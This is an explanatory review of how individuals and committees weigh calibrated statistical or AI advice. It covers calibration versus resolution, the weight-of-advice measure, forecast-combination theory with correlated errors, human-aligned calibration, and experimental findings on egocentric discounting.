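# How human groups discount or overweight calibrated machine advice

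## What calibration, advice weight and group decision mean

Machine advice is a prediction, score or recommendation that a statistical model or AI system gives to people who make the decision themselves. Examples include a credit score shown to a loan officer and a chatbot's answer to a committee's question. Researchers study whether such advice changes people's decisions and whether people give it too little or too much weight. Both questions are harder to answer for groups because the members also influence one another.

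Suppose three officials in a city's building department have to judge whether a contractor will finish a new school by September. If not, they should order temporary classrooms now. All three lean towards "on time". A statistical model of past building projects puts the probability of delay at 85%, and about 85% of the projects to which it gave that probability did run late. The officials probably shouldn't just follow the model, because one of them may have visited the site last week, and the model has no data on the visit. But all three may be relying on the same optimistic phone call from the contractor. The outcome won't settle who reasoned better, since about 15 in every 100 such projects finish on time.

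### Calibration and resolution

The model discussed here is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Calibration is valuable but not enough, because the probabilities also need resolution, which is how well they separate cases that turn out differently.

Three advisers estimate the chance of delay for ten schools, five of which end up late. Adviser A gives five of the schools an 80% chance of delay, and four of those run late. It gives the other five 20%, and one of those runs late. Adviser B knows only the base rate, the overall share of schools that run late, and gives all ten schools 50%. Adviser C splits the schools into the same two groups as A but gives them 95% and 5%.

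| Adviser | Stated chance of delay | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The Brier score in the last column is a common overall measure of probability forecasts, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the school was late and 0 if it was not. The two middle columns show its calibration error and resolution. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share of late schools in each batch, here (0.95 − 0.80)² for C. Resolution is the squared gap between each batch's actual share and the overall share, here (0.80 − 0.50)². The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a constant for how unpredictable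 the cases are to begin with, which is 0.25 when half the schools are late.

Adviser B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same number to a school with flooded foundations as to one that needs only a coat of paint. The only thing anyone could learn from B is that half of all schools run late. Adviser C is overconfident but much more useful than B, and a panel that had kept C's past forecasts could correct for the overconfidence by reading every 95% as 80%.

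In real systems too, better-calibrated probabilities can be less helpful to the people who see them. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used an image classifier that distinguished cancerous white blood cells from others with about 94% accuracy, and showed people different sets of probabilities for it. The original probabilities were too cautious for so accurate a model, while a recalibrated set matched its actual accuracy. When the 300 novices later judged new cells without the AI, only those who had practised with the overcautious version had become better calibrated themselves. Calibration describes how well a model's probabilities match outcomes, so their effect on people has to be measured separately.

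Calibration is an average over all the cases that get a given number, including cases where well-informed people disagree with the model. Suppose a model gives each of 100 schools an 85% chance of running late, and 85 do. Officials who know the sites might expect 20 of the schools to be on time. If 12 of those 20 are late, along with 73 of the other 80, the model is still calibrated, but the right probability for the 20 schools on which the officials disagree with it is 60%. A panel therefore cannot work out how far to move toward an adviser's forecast from the adviser's calibration alone.

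### The judge-advisor system and the weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far people actually move toward advice with the judge-advisor system. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) credits the system to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A judge, who can be a person or a group, makes a first judgment, receives advice, and then gives a final judgment. In a simple version described in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again beside their own first answer and another student's, and gave a final estimate, with a small bonus for accuracy.

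The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the final judgment minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first. Say an official first guesses that a job will take 100 days, the model estimates 160, and the official settles on 118. The official has moved 18 of the 60 days between the first guess and the advice, so the weight is 18/60, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it.

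The measure makes sense only if the final judgment falls between the first one and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases, and it is undefined when the advice equals the first judgment. A weight of 0 can mean that someone ignored the advice or that they took it as confirmation. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident. An average weight can also hide differences between individuals. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while seven ignore it. Of the 450 answers in Yaniv's first study, 58% had weights of 0.3 or less and 22% had weights of 0.7 or more.

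Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low depends on the benchmark weight, which is the weight that would make final judgments most accurate over many similar questions, given how good the judge and the adviser are and how far their errors overlap. The ideal weight for a single answer can't be known beforehand. In a sample question that Yaniv prints, a student who has dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 sees an adviser's estimate of 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight for that answer is 36/75, or 0.48, but the student could only work that out after learning the correct date. The benchmark weight also depends on where the adviser's information comes from. An adviser who has only read the same newspaper as the judge deserves less weight than an equally accurate one with separate information.

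Advice gets too little weight when its weight is below this benchmark, and too much when it is above. Egocentric discounting is giving advice too little weight because one gives too much to one's own first opinion. Overweighting is giving advice too much weight. The size and direction of the error can depend on the benchmark. The students in Yaniv's data gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, which was 0.23 below equal weighting but only 0.17 below the 0.44 that Yaniv calculated from the true answers. If the adviser had picked years at random, 0.27 would have been far too high.

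Yes-or-no tasks need a different score. The officials either order the classrooms or don't, so there is no halfway point from which to compute a weight. (If they state probabilities, the weight of advice becomes usable again.) Experimenters instead count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100. One panel accepts 60 of the 80 right recommendations and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. It looks discerning, but it is right only 76 times, fewer than if it had always followed the model. Another panel accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, and is right 82 times. A single "reliance" figure would combine right and wrong acceptances and hide this difference. Both panels reject some right advice and accept some wrong advice, so each gives too little weight in some cases and too much in others.

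A group can reason correctly and still accept wrong advice. A panel with no information of its own can do no better than to follow advice given with calibrated 85% confidence, and it will still be wrong in 15% of those cases.

### Three settings for a group and a machine

When a group receives machine advice, the members talk, see the recommendation, and decide, while the machine takes no part in the discussion. This is the judge-advisor system with a group as the judge, but the weight of advice is harder to calculate because a group often has no initial judgment of its own, only its members' separate ones. Suppose three members estimate 90, 100 and 140 days, the advice is 160, and the group settles on 118. Measured from the members' average of 110, the weight of advice is 8/50, or 0.16. Measured from the middle estimate of 100, it is 18/60, or 0.3. Comparing group weights across experiments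 therefore requires checking which starting point each experiment used.

A machine can also take part in the discussion as a member of the group. People can then question it, and its answer may change in response, so there may be no fixed piece of advice to put into the formula. Researchers can compare the decisions of groups with and without the machine, or track who changed their mind after which remark, but they may not be able to calculate how much weight the group gave its advice.

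In the remaining setting, a rule combines the judgments, so nobody has to be persuaded. Suppose the three officials privately put the chance of delay at 30%, 35% and 40%, and the model puts it at 85%. Averaging all four equally gives 47.5%, while giving the model half the weight gives 60%. A majority vote goes three to one for "on time". Whether the city orders classrooms therefore depends on the rule someone chose. Egocentric discounting can still affect that choice, or the final decision if the officials can override the result.

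### How well current AI systems signal what they do not know

All of this assumes that the adviser is calibrated. One can check this for a statistical model with a long record on one kind of case, but the 2026 evidence is mixed on the calibration of the general-purpose AI systems that committees increasingly have available.

The most widely reported figures concern guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that asks a model factual questions without search tools and instructs it to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its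 Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's next models at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures come from a revised set of 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing them with scores on the 2025 original.

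A model with a high guessing rate can still know more than one with a low rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% guessing rate means it got roughly 5 wrong per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has an overall score of 48. If that is still right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, as in the 2025 version, it got about 65 right and 17 wrong. It would then have known more than Carbon, but its answers would have been less safe to take at face value, since about four in five were right, compared with more than nine in ten of Carbon's.

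Guessing rate and calibration both depend on how well a system distinguishes the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, but they measure different things. A model that attempts every question, states 60% confidence each time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its guessing rate is 100%. If a model abstains unless its confidence is very high, it can have a tiny guessing rate even though its stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy.

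Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities. For its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 hard questions, Scale AI computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of 200 questions, the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than calibrated random guessing. Two models scored better than the human tester, though one tester is a weak basis for comparing machines with people.

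The worst calibration figures come from difficult material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351. An adviser who gave every problem the base rate of 10.3% would have scored much better, at about 0.09, but would have been no help in choosing between problems. The model tended to give higher chances to the problems it settled, so a mathematician could use that ordering after discounting the numbers heavily.

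In general, whether such a correction helps depends on how much the stated confidence varies. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 on average and was right about 82% of the time. A panel could correct for this by reading 98 as 82, but if nearly every answer comes with a 98, the corrected adviser is much like B, calibrated but with hardly any resolution, and the panel still has to find out which answers are wrong.

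## Theory: how much weight calibrated advice deserves

For estimates such as a number of days, the method for calculating the benchmark weight of advice predates modern AI. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on weighting two forecasts of the same quantity. Advice in the form of a probability requires a different calculation, and its calibration only partly determines how much weight it deserves.

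### One judge and one adviser

Suppose an official and a model each estimate how long a building job will take. Both are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero over many jobs. Their errors are also independent, so the size of the official's mistake on a job gives no hint about the model's. Let V_J be the official's error variance (the average squared error) and V_A the model's. If the official moves a fraction w of the way to the advice, the final error is (1 − w) times the official's error plus w times the model's. Squaring that and averaging over many jobs gives

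final error variance = (1 − w)² × V_J + w² × V_A.

The product of the two errors drops out because it averages zero when they are independent. The sum is smallest at

benchmark weight = V_J / (V_J + V_A).

The table sets the official's own error variance to 1 and compares the benchmark with a weight of 0.3, which is close to the mean of 0.27 in Yaniv's data.

| Adviser's error variance | Benchmark weight | Final variance at the benchmark | Final variance at a weight of 0.3 |
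|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

An official who discounts an equally good adviser loses little accuracy. A weight of 0.3 still gives 84% of the possible improvement. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the official's, the possible improvement is much larger, but the same weight gives only 61% of it. If the adviser is poor enough, a weight of 0.3 is worse than ignoring the advice.

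The final variance exceeds its minimum by (w − benchmark)² × (V_J + V_A). A weight that is 0.2 too high therefore adds as much variance as one that is 0.2 too low, and any weight above twice the benchmark is worse than ignoring the advice. These figures also assume that the official moves 30% of the way every time. If the mean weight of 0.3 comes instead from adopting an equally good adviser's estimate outright three times in ten, the advice brings no gain, because each adoption replaces one error with another of the same typical size.

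### Panels and overlapping errors

If a panel of n equally accurate members with independent errors averages its estimates, its error variance is V_J / n. The benchmark weight for an adviser who is as accurate as one member is therefore 1/(n + 1), which counts every opinion equally. Three officials should give such an adviser a weight of 0.25. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of one member's, the benchmark becomes 4/(n + 4), which is 0.57 for three officials and 0.25 for twelve. A large panel may therefore be right to give an adviser a low weight even when the adviser is more accurate than any of its members.

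That holds only if the members really are independent. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is V_J × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. With a correlation of 0.5, three officials should give an equally good outside adviser 0.4 instead of 0.25. A hundred officials should give that adviser about 0.34, where the 1/(n + 1) rule gives 0.01, because a hundred people whose errors overlap that much are worth about two independent ones. (Psychologists dispute whether pairs, who move less than individuals do, discount too much, and the dispute turns largely on this correlation.)

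The adviser's errors can also overlap with the judge's. With C for their covariance, the average product of the two errors, the benchmark becomes

(V_J − C) / (V_J + V_A − 2C).

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates the general version for any number of forecasters, assuming unbiased forecasts, squared-error loss and weights that sum to one. The effect of overlap depends on who is better:

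- If judge and adviser are equally good, the benchmark stays at 0.5, but there is less to gain. With a correlation of 0.5 the best achievable variance is 0.75, not 0.50.
- If the adviser's variance is a quarter of the judge's, a correlation of 0.5 raises the benchmark from 0.8 to 1. The judge should simply adopt the advice.
- If the adviser's variance is four times the judge's, the same correlation lowers the benchmark from 0.2 to 0.

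A weight of 0 suits an adviser who has read only the judge's newspaper, when the judge knows much else besides.

### When nobody knows how good the adviser is

Real panels have to estimate these quantities, which adds error. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains why weights estimated from past errors often do worse than a plain average: uncertainty in the weight raises the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the true benchmark is 0.6. Always using 0.5 adds about 0.017 to the final variance, on the scale of the table above. A panel that estimates the benchmark, and is typically off by 0.2 in either direction, adds about 0.067, four times as much. The estimated weight is even less reliable when the forecasters' errors are highly correlated.

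In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a cautious judge should do in this position. In their basic model, errors follow a bell curve, and the judge knows their own accuracy and how their forecasts correlate with the machine's, but not how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out how good the predictions were. The scientist wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the machine and sometimes does better.

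If the scientist knew the machine's accuracy, any information they didn't already have would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain is available if the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and its errors don't correlate positively with the scientist's. If the errors may correlate positively, a guaranteed gain exists only when

largest plausible error covariance < smallest plausible covariance between machine and truth × share of the variation that the scientist's own forecasts leave unexplained.

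An expert who explains half the variation can therefore tolerate an overlap of up to half the machine's minimum covariance with the truth, while one who explains 90% can tolerate only a tenth. On real forecasting and social science benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting the models to focus on what others may have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it. Some of what looks like egocentric discounting could be reasonable caution about an adviser of unknown quality.

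If an adviser is calibrated, the covariance between its estimates and the truth equals the variance of the estimates, which the judge can measure without waiting for outcomes. That covariance was the only unknown in the bell-curve model, so a judge who can trust the adviser's calibration can calculate exactly how much weight the advice deserves.

The best way to combine the two forecasts may not be a weighted average. Suppose jobs take 100 days on average, the judge and the adviser are both calibrated, each forecast alone explains half the variation in job length, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5. The best estimate then starts at 100 and adds two thirds of each forecast's difference from 100. If both forecast 140, the best estimate is about 153. Each forecast is kept close to the average because its maker had limited evidence, and combining two separate bodies of evidence justifies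 an estimate further from the average.

### Advice in the form of a probability

Something similar holds for yes-or-no questions, where the convenient quantity is the odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Take the three officials who think the school will be on time. Say that each puts the chance of delay at 40% (odds of 0.67), that the model puts it at 85% (odds of 5.67), and that half of all schools run late, so the prior odds are even. If all four are calibrated and their evidence is independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule is to multiply the odds or, equivalently, add their logarithms, the log-odds:

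5.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 1.68, which is a probability of about 63%.

Three people who each give "on time" a 60% probability therefore don't outweigh one model that gives "late" 85%. It would take five such people to bring the probability of "late" below 50%.

Suppose instead that all three officials rely on the same optimistic phone call from the contractor. They share one piece of evidence, so their odds count once, which gives 5.67 × 0.67 ≈ 3.78, or about 79%. If the model's data already include what the contractor said, the officials add nothing and the answer stays at 85%. Measured from the officials' shared 40%, the right weight of advice is about 0.5 in the first case, 0.87 in the second and 1 in the third, even though the stated probabilities are the same in all three.

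The prior matters just as much. If only 30% of schools run late, an official who puts the chance at 40% is more worried than usual. The panel then has to divide each person's odds by the prior odds before multiplying. If the evidence is independent, the same four figures now give about 96%. A panel that hears three people "leaning towards on time" would miss this.

The best estimate can also be more extreme than the advice. An official at 60% for delay who hears an independent estimate of 85% should move to about 89%, which is a weight of advice of roughly 1.2, outside the measure's usual range. An adviser who gives every school the base rate adds no information, because the adviser's odds always equal the prior odds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder form of this problem on some of its datasets, where a model's confidence was much the same for its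 right and wrong answers.

People who don't notice shared evidence will count it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the person and the machine each draw on part of a common pool of information, and the person treats the machine's signal as independent. The effect of the advice is the value of the information the machine adds, minus a penalty for combining the two signals badly. If little of the machine's information overlaps with the person's, advice helps even when the machine is weak. At intermediate overlap, a weak machine makes the person worse, and only a strong one helps. When the overlap is large, the person would do better to decide alone or hand the decision to the machine. These results follow from assumptions about how people combine signals,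 so they show how much the mistake would harm decisions but not how often people make it.

### Why calibration is not enough

The multiplication rule relied on independence, which calibration does not establish. For example, a model and an official might each give only two figures, 40% and 60%, for the chance that a school is late, with all four combinations equally common.

| Model | Official | Share of schools that run late |
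|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |

The model is calibrated. The schools it puts at 40% run late 50% of the time in one row and 30% in the other, which averages 40%, and the same check works for its 60%. The official is calibrated too. Yet when the official puts a school at 40%, a higher figure from the model should *lower* everyone's estimate, from 50% to 30%. This could happen if the model raises its estimate because of an unpaid bill, while officials who know that the contractor has settled it keep their estimates low.

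Combining the model's forecast with the official's matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose that ordering classrooms nobody needs costs $40,000, lacking them when they are needed costs $60,000, and a right decision costs nothing. Ordering is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of delay is above 40%. The best policy is to order only when both forecasts are 40% or both are 60%, for an average cost of $15,000 per school. But no sensible person would find that policy by thinking about what the forecasts mean, since anyone who orders when both are 40% will surely also order when one is 60% and the other 40%. If a higher forecast can never lead to ordering less, the best policy is to order only when both are 60%, at an average cost of $17,500. Following the model alone, or the official alone, costs an average of $20,000.

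Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can happen in infinitely many situations. Their setting has a yes-or-no outcome, a yes-or-no decision that is worth more when it matches the outcome, and a person who forms a confidence level before seeing the model's. They call a policy monotone if someone who would act on one pair of confidence figures would also act on any pair in which both figures are at least as high. Even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's higher confidence corresponds to a higher true rate, every monotone policy can fall short of the best one. The loss arises when the decision threshold lies between two true rates that are in the wrong order, here between 30% and 50%. If ordering were worthwhile only above 55%, the wrong order in the table would cause no loss.

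Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. A model is perfectly aligned with a person if, whenever the model and the person both give one group of cases at least as high a figure as another, the true rate in that group is also at least as high. Some monotone policy is then optimal. If alignment is slightly imperfect, some monotone policy is still nearly optimal, and the theorem bounds the loss. The bound can be loose. For the table above, it allows a loss of up to $24,000 per school, while the actual loss is $2,500.

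One way to get alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately within each level of the person's own confidence. In the table, the model would have to give 50% and 30% in the two rows where the official is at 40%, and 30% and 90% in the other two. It can do this only if it first receives the official's figure and has enough past outcomes at each confidence level to learn from. Its number is then already the final answer, because it includes the information in the official's confidence, and the official has nothing left to weigh after seeing the advice.

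There is some evidence that people use confidence monotonically. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, taken from an existing dataset. The higher the AI's confidence in an outcome, the more people's own confidence shifted upwards, whatever they had thought at first. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they later varied alignment in a card game and found that people made better decisions when it was higher.

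In principle, people could also learn a strange pattern like the one in the table from experience. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure how hard that is by regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, every learning method has regret of at least order √(H × B × T) in some situations, where H is the number of confidence levels the person uses and B the number the AI uses. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to order √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses.

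Alignment reduces how much people have to learn. If someone distinguishes four levels of their own confidence and the AI can give any of 100 percentages, they would otherwise have to learn about 400 combinations separately. Under alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the AI's percentage for each of their own confidence levels, so they have only four numbers to learn. A building department that judges twenty schools a year could learn four cut-offs but hardly 400 combinations.

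The result assumes that the AI doesn't change and that people see the outcome whichever way they decide. The second condition holds for schools but not for loans, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. On data from two earlier studies, the method beat, in all but one case, a learner that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The method requires only that the true rate rises with the AI's confidence at each level of the person's confidence.

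### No rule is safe in every situation

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that averaging two calibrated probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, can give less accurate answers than either agent alone. The theorem covers two or more calibrated agents predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and a fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or a no. The rule's designer knows nothing about how the agents' probabilities relate to each other. If the rule's share of right answers is never lower than that of the *least* accurate agent in any possible situation, then the rule always follows the same agent, apart from ties and cases where another agent is completely certain.

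The proof builds a bad situation for any other rule. For averaging, the construction can produce these 24 schools:

| Number of schools | Model's chance of delay | Official's chance of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 40% | on time |
| 7 | 70% | 100% | late |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | late |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | on time |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | late |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | late |

The model and the official are both calibrated. The model gives ten schools a 70% chance of running late, and seven do. It gives five a 40% chance, and two do. The official's figures work out the same way. If each predicts "late" for any school above 50%, each alone is right about 19 schools. Averaging their figures gives 55% for the six schools that finish on time, so it is wrong about all six and right about only 18. Following the more confident of the two also gets 18 right. Both rules are wrong about exactly those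 schools where neither party is sure and one correctly predicts an on-time finish.

The exception for certainty is useful. If the officials follow the model except when one of them is certain, they get 21 schools right. Peng and colleagues suggest this division of labour, where one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. But the theorem requires certainty, and calibrated 95% confidence isn't enough because it may be far off in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees.

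The result also depends on scoring by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse agent. In the 24 schools, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.138 for either party alone to 0.104, even though it lowers the number of right decisions. A committee that reports a probability to someone else can therefore average with some confidence, but the guarantee does not extend to one that must answer yes or no.

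The theorem describes the worst case and does not imply that people and machines usually combine badly. It does not apply to a designer who knows that the two parties' evidence is independent, or who has a record of both parties' past probabilities and the outcomes. A record of two hundred past cases would reveal the pattern in the table above, but few committees keep one.

### Combining and delegating

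Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study systems that do have such data. They assume that the model and the person are each calibrated over their own grouping of cases, and that the person reports an answer without a probability.

In one approach, a second model learns to combine the first model's probabilities with the person's answer. Even the best possible combination stays calibrated over the first model's groups but, under fairly mild conditions, not over the person's. This is because an official who says "late" may privately be 55% or 95% sure, and the second model receives only the word. The result holds only if the person gives the same answer in two kinds of case that have different true rates and that the first model doesn't tell apart. In simulations, the combined predictor's calibration error was zero over the first model's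 groups. Over the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the person and the first model had related information and 0.14 when they had separate information.

Another approach multiplies the model's probabilities by the person's past hit and error rates. Like the log-odds calculation, it assumes that the model's and the person's judgments are independent given the truth. When both judge the same material, a better model can make the combined result worse. If the model already gives the exact probability for each case, any informative answer from the person pushes the result away from it. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with 28,997 human classifications of images, and the best-calibrated version of their classifier never produced the best combination. On skin lesion images, they replaced the person with a simulated one that used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while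 the classifier used only the image. The best-calibrated classifier then gave the best result.

A system can also delegate, sending each case either to the model or to the person. Delegation leaves the calibration of each unchanged, but the system's accuracy now depends on the component that assigns the cases. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this component minimises errors if and only if it groups cases finely enough to pick out exactly those where the person is more likely to be right, assuming its estimates are calibrated and ties are negligible. The more specialised the person's knowledge is, the more information about it the component needs, until it has almost enough to make the decisions itself.

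Information that the person has and the system lacks sets a harder limit. Suppose a model judges 80% of schools correctly. An official judges 95% correctly after visiting the site and 60% otherwise, and visits half the sites. Without data on visits, the system can only use the official's average accuracy of 77.5%, so it always chooses the model and scores 80%. With that data, it could send the visited cases to the official and score 87.5%. In this example, the easiest improvement is to have officials tick a box on a form if they have visited the site.

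## Experiments on one person receiving advice

People in judge-advisor experiments usually move towards the advice and become more accurate, but they give it less than the benchmark weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this egocentric discounting in three studies. They also found that people revise their opinion of an adviser asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

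### How far people move

In Yaniv's study of historical dates, students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, the average amount by which the students underweighted it, would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%. This fits the theory that when an adviser is as good as the person advised, most of the benefit comes from giving the advice some weight.

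The better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. The less-informed half was right to give advice more weight, but both halves gave it too little. Before seeing any advice, the better-informed students were off by 46 years on average and the others by 66, while the advisers were off by about 50. If the errors were independent, the benchmark weights would be roughly 0.47 for the better-informed half and 0.64 for the other, each about 0.3 higher than the weight the students gave.

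Knowledge also changed how people treated surprising advice. In a second study, with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. The other half gave near and distant advice about the same weight. Discounting distant advice makes sense if advisers sometimes make wild errors. If errors follow a bell curve, though, the benchmark weight is the same at any distance, and people who discount distant advice give less weight to the advice that could change their answer most.

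*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 data sets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers whom the experimenters had presented as low in quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards high-quality ones. The advice's actual accuracy did not independently predict its weight, although the researchers could code accuracy for only 35% of the effects. The true average is probably a little lower than 0.39, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the literature and experimenters usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of 0 rather than a negative number.

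An adviser who is better than the judge deserves more than half the weight, so judges may fall furthest short of the ideal weight with the best advisers. A weight of 0.48 for a high-quality adviser is nearly ideal only if the benchmark is 0.5.

Researchers can only estimate the benchmark in most of these experiments, but Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, built a task in which they could calculate it. In their first study, 83 German students estimated the annual rainfall of 72 Asian cities from up to five imprecise weather-station readings. A simulated colleague then gave an estimate based on up to five separate readings of the same precision, and the students saw how many it had used. If the student and the colleague both average their readings, the benchmark is the colleague's share of all the readings.

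| Readings | Benchmark weight | Actual mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Student and adviser have equally many | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Student has none, adviser has at least one | 1 | 0.89 |
| Student has at least one, adviser has none | 0 | 0.08 |

In the bottom row, the students knew the adviser was picking a number at random. The same people underweighted good advice and overweighted worthless advice. The weight they gave advice increased with its quality, but not enough. The narrow range from 32% to 48% in the meta-analysis suggests the same thing.

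### What the average conceals

Someone who moved 44% of the way every time would be almost as accurate as someone who always moved 50%, but few people behave like that. In the rainfall task, weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, even when the student and the adviser had the same number of readings. Soll and Larrick (2009) describe two basic strategies that would produce this pattern, choosing one of the two estimates or averaging them, and found that averaging was more effective.

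In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented at a 2026 conference, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues model these choices directly. Their "hurdle" model separates whether a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises from how far the person moves if they compromise. They analyzed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but responses varied a great deal across studies and individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

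The mixture matters for accuracy. Suppose people ignore an equally good, independent adviser 40% of the time, split the difference 50% of the time and adopt the advice 10% of the time. Their mean weight is 0.35. If their own error variance is 1, their final variance averages 0.75. People who moved 35% of the way every time would have a final variance of about 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.50. The two groups have the same average weight, but the first gets only half of the possible benefit. (This assumes that people can't tell when the adviser is right. If they can, choosing may beat averaging.)

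In Schultze and Chen's second study, 149 German and 142 Chinese students received the same advice on the same 12 rainfall problems. The mean weight on the advice was 0.37 for the German students and only slightly higher, 0.44, for the Chinese students. But the most common German response was to ignore the advice, while the most common Chinese response was to average it with the first estimate.

### Why people favour their own opinion

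Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's. This fits well with the finding that people who know more, and so presumably have more reasons, give advice less weight. It also fits a third study, in which a computer generated advice that pointed either towards the truth or away from it. People gave the helpful advice more weight, apparently because they could recall something that supported it.

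If missing reasons were the main obstacle, though, supplying reasons should help. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it came with a justification. Moral questions have no agreed answers, so this is weak evidence about how people use advice when making estimates. The rainfall task is a better test because the students knew that the adviser had the same kind of evidence as they did, and how much it had. They still discounted the advice, but by only 0.06. Unequal access to reasons may therefore explain much of the usual shortfall, although we can't tell how much by comparing different studies.

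Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first number people write down pulls their later answers towards it. The students with no readings had only guessed, so they had no reasons to protect, yet they left 11% of the weight on their guess. Part of that may be carelessness, since the weight on advice cannot exceed 1 and errors can only lower it. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment that adds support for anchoring. Participants often ignored someone else's estimate when revising their own, but averaged the estimates when combining those of other people, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

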